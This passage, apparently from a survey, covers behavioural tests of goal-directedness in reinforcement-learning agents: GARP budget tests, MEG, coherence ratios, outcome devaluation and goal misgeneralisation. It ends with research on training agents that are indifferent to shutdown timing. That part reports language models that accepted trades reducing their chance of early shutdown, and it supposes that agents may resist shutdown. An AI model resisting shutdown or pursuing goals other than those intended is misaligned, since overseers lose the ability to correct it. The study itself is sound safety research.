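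$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{1}{900}$$

The agent errs on a tenth of its choices but violates GARP in only one of every 900 pairs of choices. If it can buy only whole units, and each error is a random pick from the seven bundles on the menu, ties at (4, 4) raise the rate to about one in 610.

One more budget makes a large difference. At prices (1, 1.25) and a budget of 10, the agent's deliberate choice is (10, 0). If it slips on the first budget and buys (2, 5) for 12, it could have had (10, 0) for 10. But when it bought (10, 0) for 10, (2, 5) would have cost only 8.25. A single slip now produces a violation. Five ninths of the random points on the first budget conflict with (10, 0) in this way, so the agent fails at least

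$$0.1 \times 0.9 \times \tfrac{5}{9} = \tfrac{1}{20}$$

of the time. Price ratios close to 1 are thus especially good at catching occasional errors by an agent with a linear reward.

A policy-gradient agent usually samples every action, so the tester must decide what counts as its choice. Always taking the most probable action removes the sampling noise, but it can also make the policy worse than the one that was trained. For example, an agent with the square-root reward that can't see what it has already collected might learn to spend each unit of energy, with a probability of two thirds, on the resource that takes less energy to collect. Its average bundle is then (8, 2), the best available, which has a reward of 4.24. If the tester makes it always take the most probable action, it collects (12, 0), which has a reward of only 3.46.

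The tester should therefore run GARP on the most probable actions, on single sampled episodes and on the average bundle for each budget. If only the single episodes fail, the agent probably has a stable preference with some noise. But averages can hide contradictions. For example, an agent that alternates between (12, 0) and (4, 4) has the same average as one that always collects (8, 2), so the tester should also check the distribution of sampled bundles.

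Kitamura and Stoye (2016), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models*, offer a test of whether the whole distribution of choices could come from a mixture of consistent choosers. For a single agent, such a mixture means that the agent draws a new utility function for every episode.

Their method cuts each budget line into "patches" wherever another budget line crosses it. The two budgets of 12 give five patches: two segments on each line and the point where they cross. Call a segment "inner" if its bundles were cheaper at the other prices. A consistent chooser may land on the inner segment of one budget, or of neither, but never of both. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the frequencies of inner choices on the two budgets, a mixture of consistent choosers can produce them exactly when

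$$q_1 + q_2 \le 1$$

The agent that always buys (2, 5) and (5, 2) has a total of 2 and fails. With more budgets, the numbers of patches and possible types of chooser grow quickly, but Kitamura and Stoye ran the test on British household spending with five goods. *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* (2026) proposes other ways to do the computation.

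This test is too lenient to establish that an agent has a preference, because a uniformly random chooser passes it. On the two budgets, its frequencies are a third each, which add up to only two thirds. Adding budgets doesn't help, because the random chooser's choices are distributed exactly like those of a chooser that draws a number *s* uniformly between 0 and 1 for each episode and maximises $x_1^{\,s}\,x_2^{\,1-s}$. The second chooser spends the fraction *s* of its budget on the first resource at any prices, so its choices are also spread evenly along every budget line. Failing the test is still informative, because it means that even changing tastes can't explain the agent's choices.

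Krishnamurthy instead assumes one utility function plus noise. The tester finds Φ, the smallest amount by which the cost comparisons must be relaxed to make Afriat's inequalities solvable. For the agent that bought (2, 5) and (5, 2), the bundle it didn't choose was 3 cheaper each time, so Φ is 3. The tester then simulates the noise alone and records the largest shift it causes in any cost comparison. If this shift reaches 3 in fewer than 5% of the simulations, the tester rejects utility maximisation, with at most a 5% risk of rejecting a true maximiser.

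This guarantee, however, assumes that the noise doesn't depend on the intended choice. An ε-greedy agent breaks this assumption, because how far a random action falls from the intended choice depends on what that choice was. For such agents, it is simpler to turn off exploration and test the greedy policy.

About 1,000 episodes per budget would be enough to estimate each frequency to within three percentage points. This is easy with a simulated agent but would not be feasible in an experiment where children choose crisps.

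### Comparison agents

Running other agents through the same test shows what a score means. The table gives their choices on the two budgets of 12.

| Comparison agent | Choices | Result | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random | Anywhere on each line | Fails once in nine tests | Measures the power of the test |
| Exact maximiser of the square-root reward | (8, 2), (2, 8) | Passes | Shows the best possible score |
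| Buys more of the expensive resource | (2, 5), (5, 2) | Fails, with a CCEI of 0.75 | Confirms that the code detects violations |
| Equal spending on both resources | (6, 3), (3, 6) | Passes | Shows what a simple rule can achieve |
| Always uses the first dispenser | (12, 0), (6, 0) | Passes | Shows what a fixed habit can achieve |
| Copies the nearest training budget | (8, 2), (2, 8) | Passes | Shows what memorisation can achieve |
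| Maximiser of $x_1 + x_2$ with 10% random choices | Usually (12, 0), (0, 12) | Fails once in 900 tests | Shows how well the test detects occasional errors |

The most important comparison is with untrained networks of the same design. A network with random weights may well favour the same action whatever its input. If the tester always selects the network's most probable action, the network might use only one dispenser and get a perfect CCEI, or collect nothing at all. A trained agent's high score is evidence that training made it consistent only if untrained copies score lower. If they don't, the tester can check whether the agent's choices respond to prices, since a network that always favours the same action won't respond to them.

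Each algorithm also needs many training runs with different random starting weights, known as seeds. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, warns that reinforcement learning is sensitive to its starting point and can settle on a poor policy without any outward sign. Forty seeds per algorithm would be reasonable. If none of the 40 agents failed, the tester could be 95% confident that fewer than about 7% of such agents would fail. If 80% of one family's agents pass and 50% of the other's do, an experiment of this size has about a four in five chance of detecting the difference. The sample size is the number of seeds, so testing one agent on thousands of budgets doesn't make up for having trained only three agents.

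The results could then fall into several patterns:

| Training budgets | Held-out budgets | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Consistent, with bundles close to the best | The agent values the resources much as the reward does, at new prices too |
| Consistent | Consistent, with bundles far from the best | The agent follows a stable preference or simple rule that differs from the reward |
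| Consistent | Inconsistent | The agent learned what to do at familiar prices, but no general way to value bundles |
| Inconsistent | Inconsistent | Training fell short, or the agent can't carry out its choices, which the episodes with a closed dispenser would reveal |
| Inconsistent only when sampled | Inconsistent only when sampled | The agent has a stable preference with noise around it |

The second pattern would be the most interesting, because the agent would look badly trained from its reward alone, while the budget test would show that its choices are consistent. The tester could then test whether agents trained from other seeds had learned the same preference, by pooling two agents' choices and running GARP on the combined list. Agents C and D from the table of averages each pass alone but fail together, because C bought (0, 6) at prices (1, 2), when D's (6, 0) would have cost half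 as much, and D bought (6, 0) at prices (2, 1), when C's (0, 6) would have cost half as much. If many pairs of agents from different seeds failed this way, training would be producing consistent agents without determining what they prefer.

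## How do other behavioural measures score goal-directedness?

GARP cannot distinguish an agent that pursues a goal from one that follows a fixed habit, since always using the first dispenser is perfectly consistent. AI researchers have proposed several other ways to score goal-directedness from behaviour. Most compare the agent's actions with those of an agent pursuing a given goal, or one of a set of possible goals.

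### How well does a goal predict the agent's actions?

In the example from MacDermott and colleagues, a mouse can go left or right. Suppose it moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is how much better we can predict the mouse's moves by assuming it wants the cheese than by guessing at random.

Few agents are perfect, so the tester needs predictions for every level of competence. For each average utility that some policy could achieve, the method takes the most random policy that achieves it. The prediction then assumes nothing about the agent except its goal and its competence. For a single decision, these policies follow the Boltzmann rule:

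$$\pi_\beta(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta U(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta U(s,a')}}$$

U(s, a) is the expected utility of action *a* in state *s*, and β represents competence. At β = 0 the policy is random, and as β grows it almost always picks the best action. When there are several decisions, U is replaced by a "soft" Q-value that allows for the agent's later mistakes. The score uses whichever β predicts the agent best:

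$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\Big(\log \pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\tfrac{1}{n_t}\Big)\Big]$$

Here $n_t$ is the number of actions available at step *t*, and the average is over the agent's own behaviour. Suppose the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. With β set to log 2, the model predicts that the mouse goes towards the cheese exactly 80% of the time. The average log-probability of its moves is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

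Fitting β makes the score independent of the units of utility. With β fixed at 1, the mouse that always reaches the cheese would score higher if the tester doubled every utility. The score still depends on the length of the task, because each decision adds evidence. The highest possible score is the sum of log $n_t$ over all decisions, so scores are comparable only between agents that did the same task.

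β can also be negative, which has an odd consequence: a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 too. MacDermott and colleagues reply that the score measures how unlikely the mouse's record is to be an accident. They suggest making the score negative for any policy that does worse than random, though they use the unsigned version for simplicity. A tester looking for unintended goals may prefer the unsigned version, since a mouse that reliably avoids cheese does seem to have a goal.

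If the tester has no particular goal in mind, a neural network can represent the utility function. The algorithm repeatedly compares the agent's average utility with that of the predicted policy, and adjusts β and the network's weights to improve the prediction. It always finds the best β for a known utility function, but a search over neural networks may stop at a local optimum, so its result is only a lower bound on the goal-directedness score.

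The tester still has to decide which outcomes the goal can be about. These can't include the agent's own actions, because every deterministic policy would then get the maximum score. In the grid with two dispensers, the final bundle is a natural choice. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can influence a variable only through an intermediate one, it is at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate variable as towards the final one. The agent's reward depends only on its bundle, so a tester who looks for goals about bundles will not miss a goal about reward.

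### Cliffs, wind and random actions

The experiments used CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent tries to reach the top right corner without entering the cliff squares along the top row, while wind sometimes pushes it upwards. MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal from one square to four and scored the best policy for each version:

| Goal squares | MEG for the true reward | MEG with the utility function unknown |
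|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Many policies do well when the goal is large, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. The scores in the last column stay high because the best policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal containing only those squares predicts the policy better than the true reward does. In the first row, the search should have scored at least 37.8 if its network could represent the true reward, so it probably got stuck.

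Random actions greatly lowered the scores. An ε-greedy agent that acted randomly 10% of the time scored 2.4 for the true reward, but 26.1 when the algorithm could choose the utility function.

The Boltzmann rule probably explains much of this difference. Suppose an ε-greedy agent takes the better action 95% of the time in two decisions, one between values of 4.9 and 5.1 and the other between 1 and 9. A single β can't fit both. The best-fitting β predicts the second decision well but gives the two actions in the first nearly equal probabilities, and the agent scores 0.53. Without exploration it would score 1.39. If the tester could choose utilities that made the two gaps equal, the exploring agent would score 0.99. As with GARP, it is better to turn exploration off before testing.

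### Does the policy look like an optimal one?

A tester can also compare two explanations of the same behaviour. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) calculates the probability that a system is an "agent", described by the goal it pursues, rather than a "device", described by a rule from inputs to outputs. A thermostat is a borderline case because "keep the room near 20 degrees" and "heat when it is below 20" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's move-choosing network is easier to describe as trying to win at Go than by listing its weights. In the paper's grid world, the calculation covered only four goals, one for each coloured balloon.

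Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, avoid listing goals by drawing reward functions at random. Their measure, a coherence ratio, is

$$G(\pi)=\frac{P(\pi\mid\text{draw a random reward, then optimise})}{P(\pi\mid\text{draw a random policy})}$$

Suppose an agent is in one of two rooms, A or B, and at each step can stay or switch. It has four possible policies. If each room has a random reward, the best policy is to go to the better room and stay there. "Go to A and stay" is therefore optimal half the time, while a random draw from the four policies produces it a quarter of the time, so its ratio is 2. "Go to B and stay" also has a ratio of 2. Switching at every step and always staying in the starting room are never optimal, so both have a ratio of 0.

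Larger environments have too many policies to count. With ten states and four actions there are already more than a million. Xu and Rivera instead generate equal numbers of optimised and random policies and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a new policy a probability *p* of being optimised, Bayes' rule gives

$$G(\pi)=\frac{p}{1-p}$$

For "go to A and stay", a perfect classifier would output 2/3, which again gives a ratio of 2. Another version of the ratio compares policies optimised for *sparse* rewards, which are attached to only a few states or moves, with policies optimised for rewards everywhere. The idea is that a goal is simpler if it concerns only a few states.

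Xu and Rivera first tried this on 10,000 random environments with ten states and four actions, where every state had an action that left the agent in place. They solved half of the environments for sparse rewards and assigned random policies to the rest. The best predictor of whether a policy was optimised or random was how often it stayed put, followed by how many other states it could reach from the states it visited. Optimised policies stayed put less and could reach more states, which earlier theoretical work had associated with seeking power. But the classifiers couldn't separate policies optimised for sparse rewards from those optimised for dense ones. In less structured environments, where transitions were random, optimal policies were spread almost evenly over all possible policies, so the ratio could barely distinguish them from random ones.

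### The Taxi classifiers

Xu and Rivera then used Taxi, a standard test environment with 500 states and six actions, in which a taxi on a small grid picks up a passenger and drops them off at a destination. They used Q-learning to train 50 agents on sparse rewards, which covered 1% of the states, and 50 on dense rewards, for 10,000 episodes each. They trained an ensemble of 40 classifiers on the resulting policies. With enough training, a classifier's loss on new policies could fall below 0.2, but they included any classifier with a loss below 0.6. Answering "50%" every time would give a loss of 0.69, so some classifiers in the ensemble may have been only slightly better than guessing.

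The classifiers generalised poorly. Taxi's ordinary reward is fairly sparse, but agents trained on it scored near zero on the sparse-versus-dense test, however long they had trained. Xu and Rivera suggest this is because a taxi can deliver its passenger only once, whereas an agent with random rewards can collect the same reward repeatedly.

They also scrambled 70 to 80 actions in each ordinary policy, so that the taxi got stuck in loops and its behaviour was no longer optimal for any value function of a certain kind. The ratings stayed about the same, although they should have fallen. Even changing every action in the scrambled policies made no difference, as long as the taxi still stayed put in the same states. The classifiers had apparently learned to detect how often a policy stays put. Xu and Rivera call this negative evidence and describe the generalisation tests as inconclusive.

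An earlier version of the experiment looked more promising. It used rewards only in final states as its sparse condition, and its classifiers seemed to pass the scrambling check. They also rated ordinary Taxi agents as goal-directed, but the ratings began to decline once the agents had trained for more than about 10,000 episodes. The classifiers had learned from agents trained for only 1,000 episodes, so the longer-trained agents were probably unlike any in their training data. It seems unlikely that the extra training made the agents less goal-directed. Because the results are so sensitive to the set-up, a high rating from such a classifier is weak evidence that a new agent is goal-directed.

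### How much reward do mistakes cost?

Qian and colleagues assume that the tester already knows the right goal. Their *rational value risk* adds up what each action costs the agent after deployment, over an episode of *H* steps:

$$\mathcal{R}(\pi)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}\big[Q^*(s_h,a_h^\circ)-Q^*(s_h,a_h)\big]$$

Q* is the true value of an action in the deployment environment, $a_h$ is the agent's action and $a_h^\circ$ is the best action. By a standard identity, this sum equals the total reward the best policy would earn minus the total reward the agent earns, so rational value risk measures performance. For example, the two losses of the agent that leaves the column of cells by the top add up to 0.9 after discounting, which is the reward it missed.

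The paper's theory is mostly about the difference between this risk and the corresponding average in training, which it calls the *rational risk gap*. It splits the gap in two. The *extrinsic* part comes from changes in the environment, and is at most

$$L_sH\,W_1(p_0^\dagger,p_0)+H^2L_s(L_p+1)\,W_1(p^\dagger,p)$$

$W_1$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The first term compares the starting states in deployment and training, and the second compares the effects of actions. The constants $L_s$ and $L_p$ limit how sharply values and the states an agent visits can change. The same change in the effects of actions can matter four times as much in an episode twice as long, because of the factor H².

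The *intrinsic* part comes from having trained on a limited number of episodes, *T*. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most

$$L_\Pi H\sqrt{2\log|A|}+2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\hat{\mathfrak{R}}_h+3H^2\sqrt{\frac{\log(4H/\delta)}{2T}}$$

The middle term measures how easily the value functions under consideration could fit random noise, and the last term shrinks as training gets longer. The first term depends on the number of actions |A| and on how strongly a change of policy affects the states visited. It does not shrink with longer training, so even unlimited training in an unchanged environment doesn't bring the bound to zero.

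To test the theory, Qian and colleagues trained Deep Q-Networks, value-based agents that use a neural network, on Taxi and on Cliff Walking, another small grid world. During training, the environment replaced a fixed share of the agent's actions, from 0% to 70%, with random ones, but it replaced none in deployment. The gap grew as the share rose. When 10% of training actions were random, penalising large weights reduced the average gap over five runs from 35.3 to 15.1 in Taxi and from 206.7 to 150.1 in Cliff Walking. Some weaker penalties had almost no effect in Cliff Walking.

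A small gap means only that an agent's losses in training and deployment are similar, not that the agent acts well. In a variant of the experiment, the gap in Cliff Walking was small early in training because the agent kept falling off the cliff, which ended the episode before it could lose much more. The gap grew as the agent learned to avoid the cliff without finding the target, and then shrank.

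Calculating the risk requires the true values, which Qian and colleagues could compute exactly because both environments are small. For larger environments, they propose using the learning algorithm's estimates. But a value-based agent without exploration always picks the action it estimates to be best, so its own estimates would never reveal a mistake, and the tester would need estimates from another source.

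Other measures of performance against a known goal also rely on knowing the right answer. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) scores agents in grid worlds by the share of their actions that are optimal. Accuracy fell as the grids became larger and more cluttered. A low score may mean that the agent has a different goal, or that it has the right goal but the grid is hard.

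### The same choices under each measure

The two budgets of 12, at prices (1, 2) and (2, 1), are simple enough to compare the measures exactly. In the table below, each shopping trip is a single choice among the 49 affordable bundles of whole units, and the reward is the total number of units bought.

| Choices | CCEI | MEG for total units | MEG for any utility over bundles | Coherence ratio | Reward lost per trip |
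|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 0), (0, 12) | 1 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 1.5 | 0 |
| (8, 2), (2, 8) | 1 | 1.14 | 3.89 | 1.5 | 2 |
| (4, 4), (4, 4) | 1 | 0.26 | 3.89 | 37 | 4 |
| (2, 5), (5, 2) | 0.75 | 0.06 | 3.20 | 0 | 5 |
| (0, 0), (0, 0) | Breaks the assumption that more is better | 3.89 | 3.89 | 37 | 12 |

The agent that buys (8, 2) and (2, 8) has a consistent but unintended goal, since it behaves as though it likes variety. It scores perfectly on both GARP and the search over utility functions, but looks mediocre when measured against the intended reward.

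The agent that collects nothing gets the maximum MEG for total units because its behaviour is perfectly predictable if it is assumed to minimise them. GARP rules out this explanation by assuming that more is better. MEG doesn't assume this, which is useful if a sixth item is worth nothing to the agent, but it also means that doing nothing can count as a goal.

The coherence ratio favours agents that always take the same bundle. The agent can afford 65 bundles under at least one of the budgets, so a random reward function makes (4, 4) the best with probability 1/65. A random policy picks (4, 4) under both budgets with probability 1/2,401. A network that ignored prices could therefore get the highest ratio in the table.

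The best available prediction for the agent that buys (2, 5) and (5, 2) is that it likes the two bundles equally and picks either with probability one half. Its MEG score is therefore lower than a consistent agent's by log 2, or 0.69. The difference would be the same if each bundle had been only slightly cheaper at the other's prices, so MEG, unlike the CCEI, does not measure the size of a violation.

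MEG also depends on which actions the tester counts as available. If the agent has to spend its whole budget, only seven bundles remain on each trip, and a random choice brings an average of 9 units instead of 6. Collecting 7 units is then well below the random average, and collecting 10 is only slightly above it. The inconsistent agent, which buys (2, 5) and (5, 2), now has a higher MEG for total units (0.57) than the agent that buys (8, 2) and (2, 8) (0.13).

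### What each measure requires

| Measure | What the tester must know | What the tester observes | What a high score means | Cost | Agent with a consistent but unintended goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GARP and the CCEI | Prices, budgets and the relevant goods, and that more is better | Choices under many budgets | One utility function fits the choices, exactly or nearly | Very low | Passes |
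| MEG, known utility | The goal to test, and how the environment responds to other policies | Action probabilities or recorded episodes | The goal, or its opposite, predicts the actions well | Repeated planning, which may be infeasible in large environments | Scores low unless the two goals call for similar or opposite actions |
| MEG, unknown utility | Which outcomes the goal may concern, and how the environment responds | Action probabilities or recorded episodes | Some goal about those outcomes predicts the actions well | Higher still, and the search may get stuck | Scores high if the search finds the goal |
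| Coherence ratio | The states, actions and transitions, and how to draw random rewards | The action in every state | The policy resembles policies optimised for random rewards | About three hours on a laptop for the Taxi experiments | Scores high in principle |
| Agents and devices | A list of possible goals and of possible rules | One or more trajectories | A listed goal explains the behaviour better than the listed rules do | Low for a few goals in a small grid | Scores high only if its goal is on the list |
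| Rational value risk | The true reward and the deployment environment | Actions in deployment | The agent loses a lot of reward | Exact only in small environments | Counts its departures from the reward as mistakes |

Unknown-utility MEG is the most useful measure to pair with a budget test when a trained agent's goal is unknown. It applies to behaviour that doesn't involve prices, such as the route an agent takes through a maze, and it can produce a candidate utility function. The budget test takes less computation and finds contradictions without searching for a utility function. Measuring the plain reward shortfall as well shows whether a consistent agent is pursuing the intended goal.

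All of these scores depend on how the tester describes the situation. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from this that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. In one of their examples, a mouse is in a grid with no cheese, so every policy is equally good at getting cheese and MEG gives them all 0. They object that 0 is also the highest score available there, so MEG can't distinguish wandering at random from pursuing cheese. But 0 seems the right score, because the mouse's behaviour in a grid without cheese gives no evidence about whether it would pursue cheese if there were any.

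Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, or to stop being hungry, and all three goals would lead to the same run. The tester can tell them apart only by creating situations in which they lead to different actions, such as by replacing the cheese with other food. GARP has the same limitation because its result depends on which goods the tester lists. Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that the calculations become intractable when several agents respond to one another, as when two mice race for the same cheese. A budget test of a single frozen agent avoids that problem.

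## What do changed environments and network probes reveal about an agent's goals?

An agent that acts to get an outcome should stop when the outcome loses its value. Psychologists have used this idea since the early 1980s to distinguish goal-directed actions from habits. AI researchers now change an agent's surroundings, reward or beliefs for much the same purpose, and some also look for plans inside its neural network.

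### Outcome devaluation

In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for food pellets, and gave them a different food regardless of what they did. They then gave each rat an aversion to one of the foods, away from the lever. Rats averse to the food they had worked for pressed the lever significantly less than rats averse to the free food. The lever delivered nothing during this test, so the rats could not have learned during it that pressing led to a food they now disliked. They must have already connected the lever with the particular food it had produced.

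Later experiments found that rats respond to devaluation after moderate training but keep pressing the lever after extensive training. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* simulates the procedure with a learner that gets a reward of 1 for pressing a lever and then entering the food tray. The simulation represents poisoning the food by changing the reward to −1.

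Two kinds of learner should behave differently in the same task. A *model-free* learner, such as Q-learning, stores a value for each action but not what the action leads to. A *model-based* learner stores what each action leads to and what each outcome is worth, and combines them when it chooses. If each run ends with the food and γ is 0.9, both learners value the lever at 0.9. Once the food is poisonous, the model-based learner calculates that pressing and then eating is worth −0.9, so it stops pressing. The model-free learner still has 0.9 stored for the lever, so it presses. With a step size of 0.1, it has to eat the poisoned food seven times before its estimate for entering the tray falls below zero.

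People show a similar link. In *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, people whose choices during training showed more signs of model-based learning later responded more to devaluation. But a learner can respond to devaluation without planning. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes the *successor representation*, a stored prediction of which states will follow, kept separate from what those states are worth. A learner that uses one adjusts immediately when a food loses its value. To show that such a learner isn't planning, the experimenter has to change where the actions lead, for example by swapping the foods behind two doors.

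A frozen policy cannot respond to devaluation if its observations don't include what an outcome is worth, because devaluation then changes neither its inputs nor its weights. This is true whichever algorithm trained it. The tester therefore has to show the agent what each outcome is worth. In the proposed experiment with two dispensers, a display could show the reward per unit of each resource, and after training the tester could set one of these rewards to zero for the first time. An agent that always uses the first dispenser satisfies GARP, but it would keep collecting that dispenser's resource even when the resource was worth nothing.

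*Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes* switched a neural-network agent's goal from the left exit of a maze to the right one. Agents trained on the old goal for 40,000 or 80,000 steps changed their behaviour significantly, and longer training made it more habitual. In *EVOKE* (2026), researchers gave an agent two goals in the same game state, with the same history and available actions. No action made progress towards both goals. Before training on altered goals, the agent chose the right action under each goal in only 19.5% of 812 such pairs, and more than half of its errors were the right action for the other goal. That training more than doubled its success rate.

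### Consistent about the wrong goal

A tester can also keep the reward the same and move the object that earns it. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) did this with actor-critic agents that learned video games from pixels. In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is called *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues something other than what its reward specified.

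The same researchers found this problem in mazes too. An agent trained with cheese in the upper right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was somewhere else. Another agent, trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, chose a yellow gem over a red diagonal line in 89% of 102 trials. A third was trained in mazes where keys were scarce and earned rewards for opening chests with them. When keys were plentiful, it collected all of them before opening the last chest, although half were useless.

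None of this requires inconsistent preferences. Suppose an agent is rewarded for collecting the first resource, whose dispenser was always blue in training, and has learned to use whichever dispenser is blue. With a budget of 12, it collects (12, 0) at prices (1, 2) and (6, 0) at prices (2, 1). If the tester swaps the colours, the agent collects (0, 6) and (0, 12) at the same prices. Each pair of choices satisfies GARP, but when the tester pools all four, (0, 6) and (6, 0) conflict just as the choices of agents C and D did, and the CCEI is 0.5. If the tester relabels the goods by colour, all four choices are consistent. Changing the environment thus helps the tester establish which goods to list.

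In CoinRun, an actor-critic agent's critic was a poor guide to what its actor would do. The critic gave its highest estimates near the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of the coin made no noticeable difference. But when Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through that wall, it did so in all 114 cases, leaving the spot the critic rated highest.

An agent can perform poorly in a changed environment because it has the wrong goal or because it has lost its skill. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) describes tests on 32 variations of 17 Atari games, many of them simplified, in which most agents did worse than on the originals. Those agents may only have lost their skill. Langosco and colleagues used the "agents and devices" calculation to distinguish the two cases in a small grid world. The probability of being an agent was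 0.9999 for a policy that went to the goal's old location and 0.07 for one that got stuck after its starting position changed.

### How much variety is enough?

More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

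*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a little variety in training levels may not be enough to teach an agent the right goal. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training levels. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training does little to correct it. In two of the paper's three environments, ordinary training produced agents with the wrong goal until the right and wrong goals called for different behavior in about 10% of levels. In the third, 1% was enough.

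Methods that choose training levels by *regret*, the difference between the best possible return and the agent's own, worked better. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so it gets more practice on those levels. The strongest version, which calculated the best possible return exactly, worked well at every tested proportion above zero. A version that estimated this return did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests.

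An agent may also have more than one goal. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines a network from Langosco and colleagues' maze experiments and finds that it goes to the corner in some mazes and to the cheese in others. These choices could be inconsistent, or they could reflect a stable trade-off between each goal and the distance to it. To find out, a tester could vary the distances to both and check whether one ranking explains the choices.

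The closest published experiment to such a test is by Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 policy-gradient agents to reach an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze, some of them with a second object as the goal in a later stage. Each agent then chose between two objects in 100 mazes for each of 276 pairs, although its training mazes had never contained more than one object. The researchers gave every object a score and assumed that

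$$P(\text{A over B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{score}_A-\text{score}_B)}}$$

If A scores one point more than B, and B one point more than C, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time. No set of scores would fit an agent that preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object was chosen more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

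That is good evidence of roughly consistent preferences in situations where training had never rewarded consistency. It falls short of a GARP test because the agents faced no prices or budgets, and the accuracy figure doesn't show whether the remaining errors came from near-ties or preference cycles. Agents also continued to favour features of their first goal after training on the second, so the latest reward function alone was not enough to predict their choices.

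### Training an agent to have no preference

An agent that prefers longer episodes might resist being shut down. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) therefore trained agents to have preferences only between episodes of the same length. They define preferences by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X, and lacks a preference if it would choose at random.

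In their main grid world, an episode lasts four steps unless the agent presses a button that adds four more. The best coin within reach is worth 2 in a short episode and 3 in a long one. The agent plays the same grid many times in a series, and the reward for a coin of value *c* is

$$\lambda^{\,N-\frac{i-1}{k}}\;\frac{c}{m}$$

Here *i* is the episode's place in the series, *N* is how many earlier episodes had the same length, *k* is the number of possible lengths, and *m* is the most the agent could collect in an episode of that length. The researchers set λ to 0.9. If the first episode was short, the multiplier for the second is 0.95 if it is also short and 1.05 if it is long. The agent can't tell where it is in the series, so it can't alternate between lengths. Its best strategy is to choose the length at random and then collect the best coin available.

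Thornley and colleagues measured neutrality by the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 1 for an even split between two lengths and 0 if the agent always chooses the same one. Agents with the new reward scored 0.9945, close to a 54–46 split. Agents with an ordinary reward scored 0.199, equivalent to picking one length about 97% of the time. The neutral agents collected 90% of the coin value available for their chosen length, compared with 94% for the ordinary ones. They were trained with REINFORCE because standard value-based methods can't learn this kind of policy. A greedy agent never randomises, and Boltzmann sampling would sometimes pick bad actions as well.

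*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that this performance measure is relative to episode length. A perfect neutral agent collects 2.5 on average in the main grid, while an agent that always presses the button can collect 3.

The neutral agent would score badly on a budget test that treats coins and time as the goods. In half of its choices, it takes 2 coins' worth and four steps when it could have had 3 coins' worth and eight steps, which contradicts the assumption that more is better. Its choices are consistent within each length, but the tester would have to know in advance that the agent has no preference between lengths to analyse them separately.

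Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proves that, under further conditions, an agent with such preferences ignores the probabilities of different episode lengths when it chooses. So it would never accept a worse result at every length to make a later shutdown more likely. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the experiments to deep networks and language models. On unfamiliar grids, two kinds of actor-critic agent scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality, while agents with an ordinary reward scored 0. The neutral agents also collected 11% and 17% more of the available coin value than their ordinary counterparts.

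The language-model results are weaker. An October 2026 update to *Towards shutdownable agents* reports new runs of those experiments, done after the researchers found that the order of the options had partly driven the original results. In one test question, the model can leave a 65% chance of early shutdown as it is, or cut it to 25% by giving up two points of quality whether shutdown comes early or late. This trade raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, but a neutral agent would refuse it. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the new reward reduced the share of answers that accepted the trade by 5 to 20 percentage points in four models. All four still accepted it in about two thirds of their answers or more. Added randomness doesn't seem to explain the whole effect. When the gain from the trade was small, one model's share fell from 71% to 45%, and randomness alone would not push it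 below half.

### Plans inside the network

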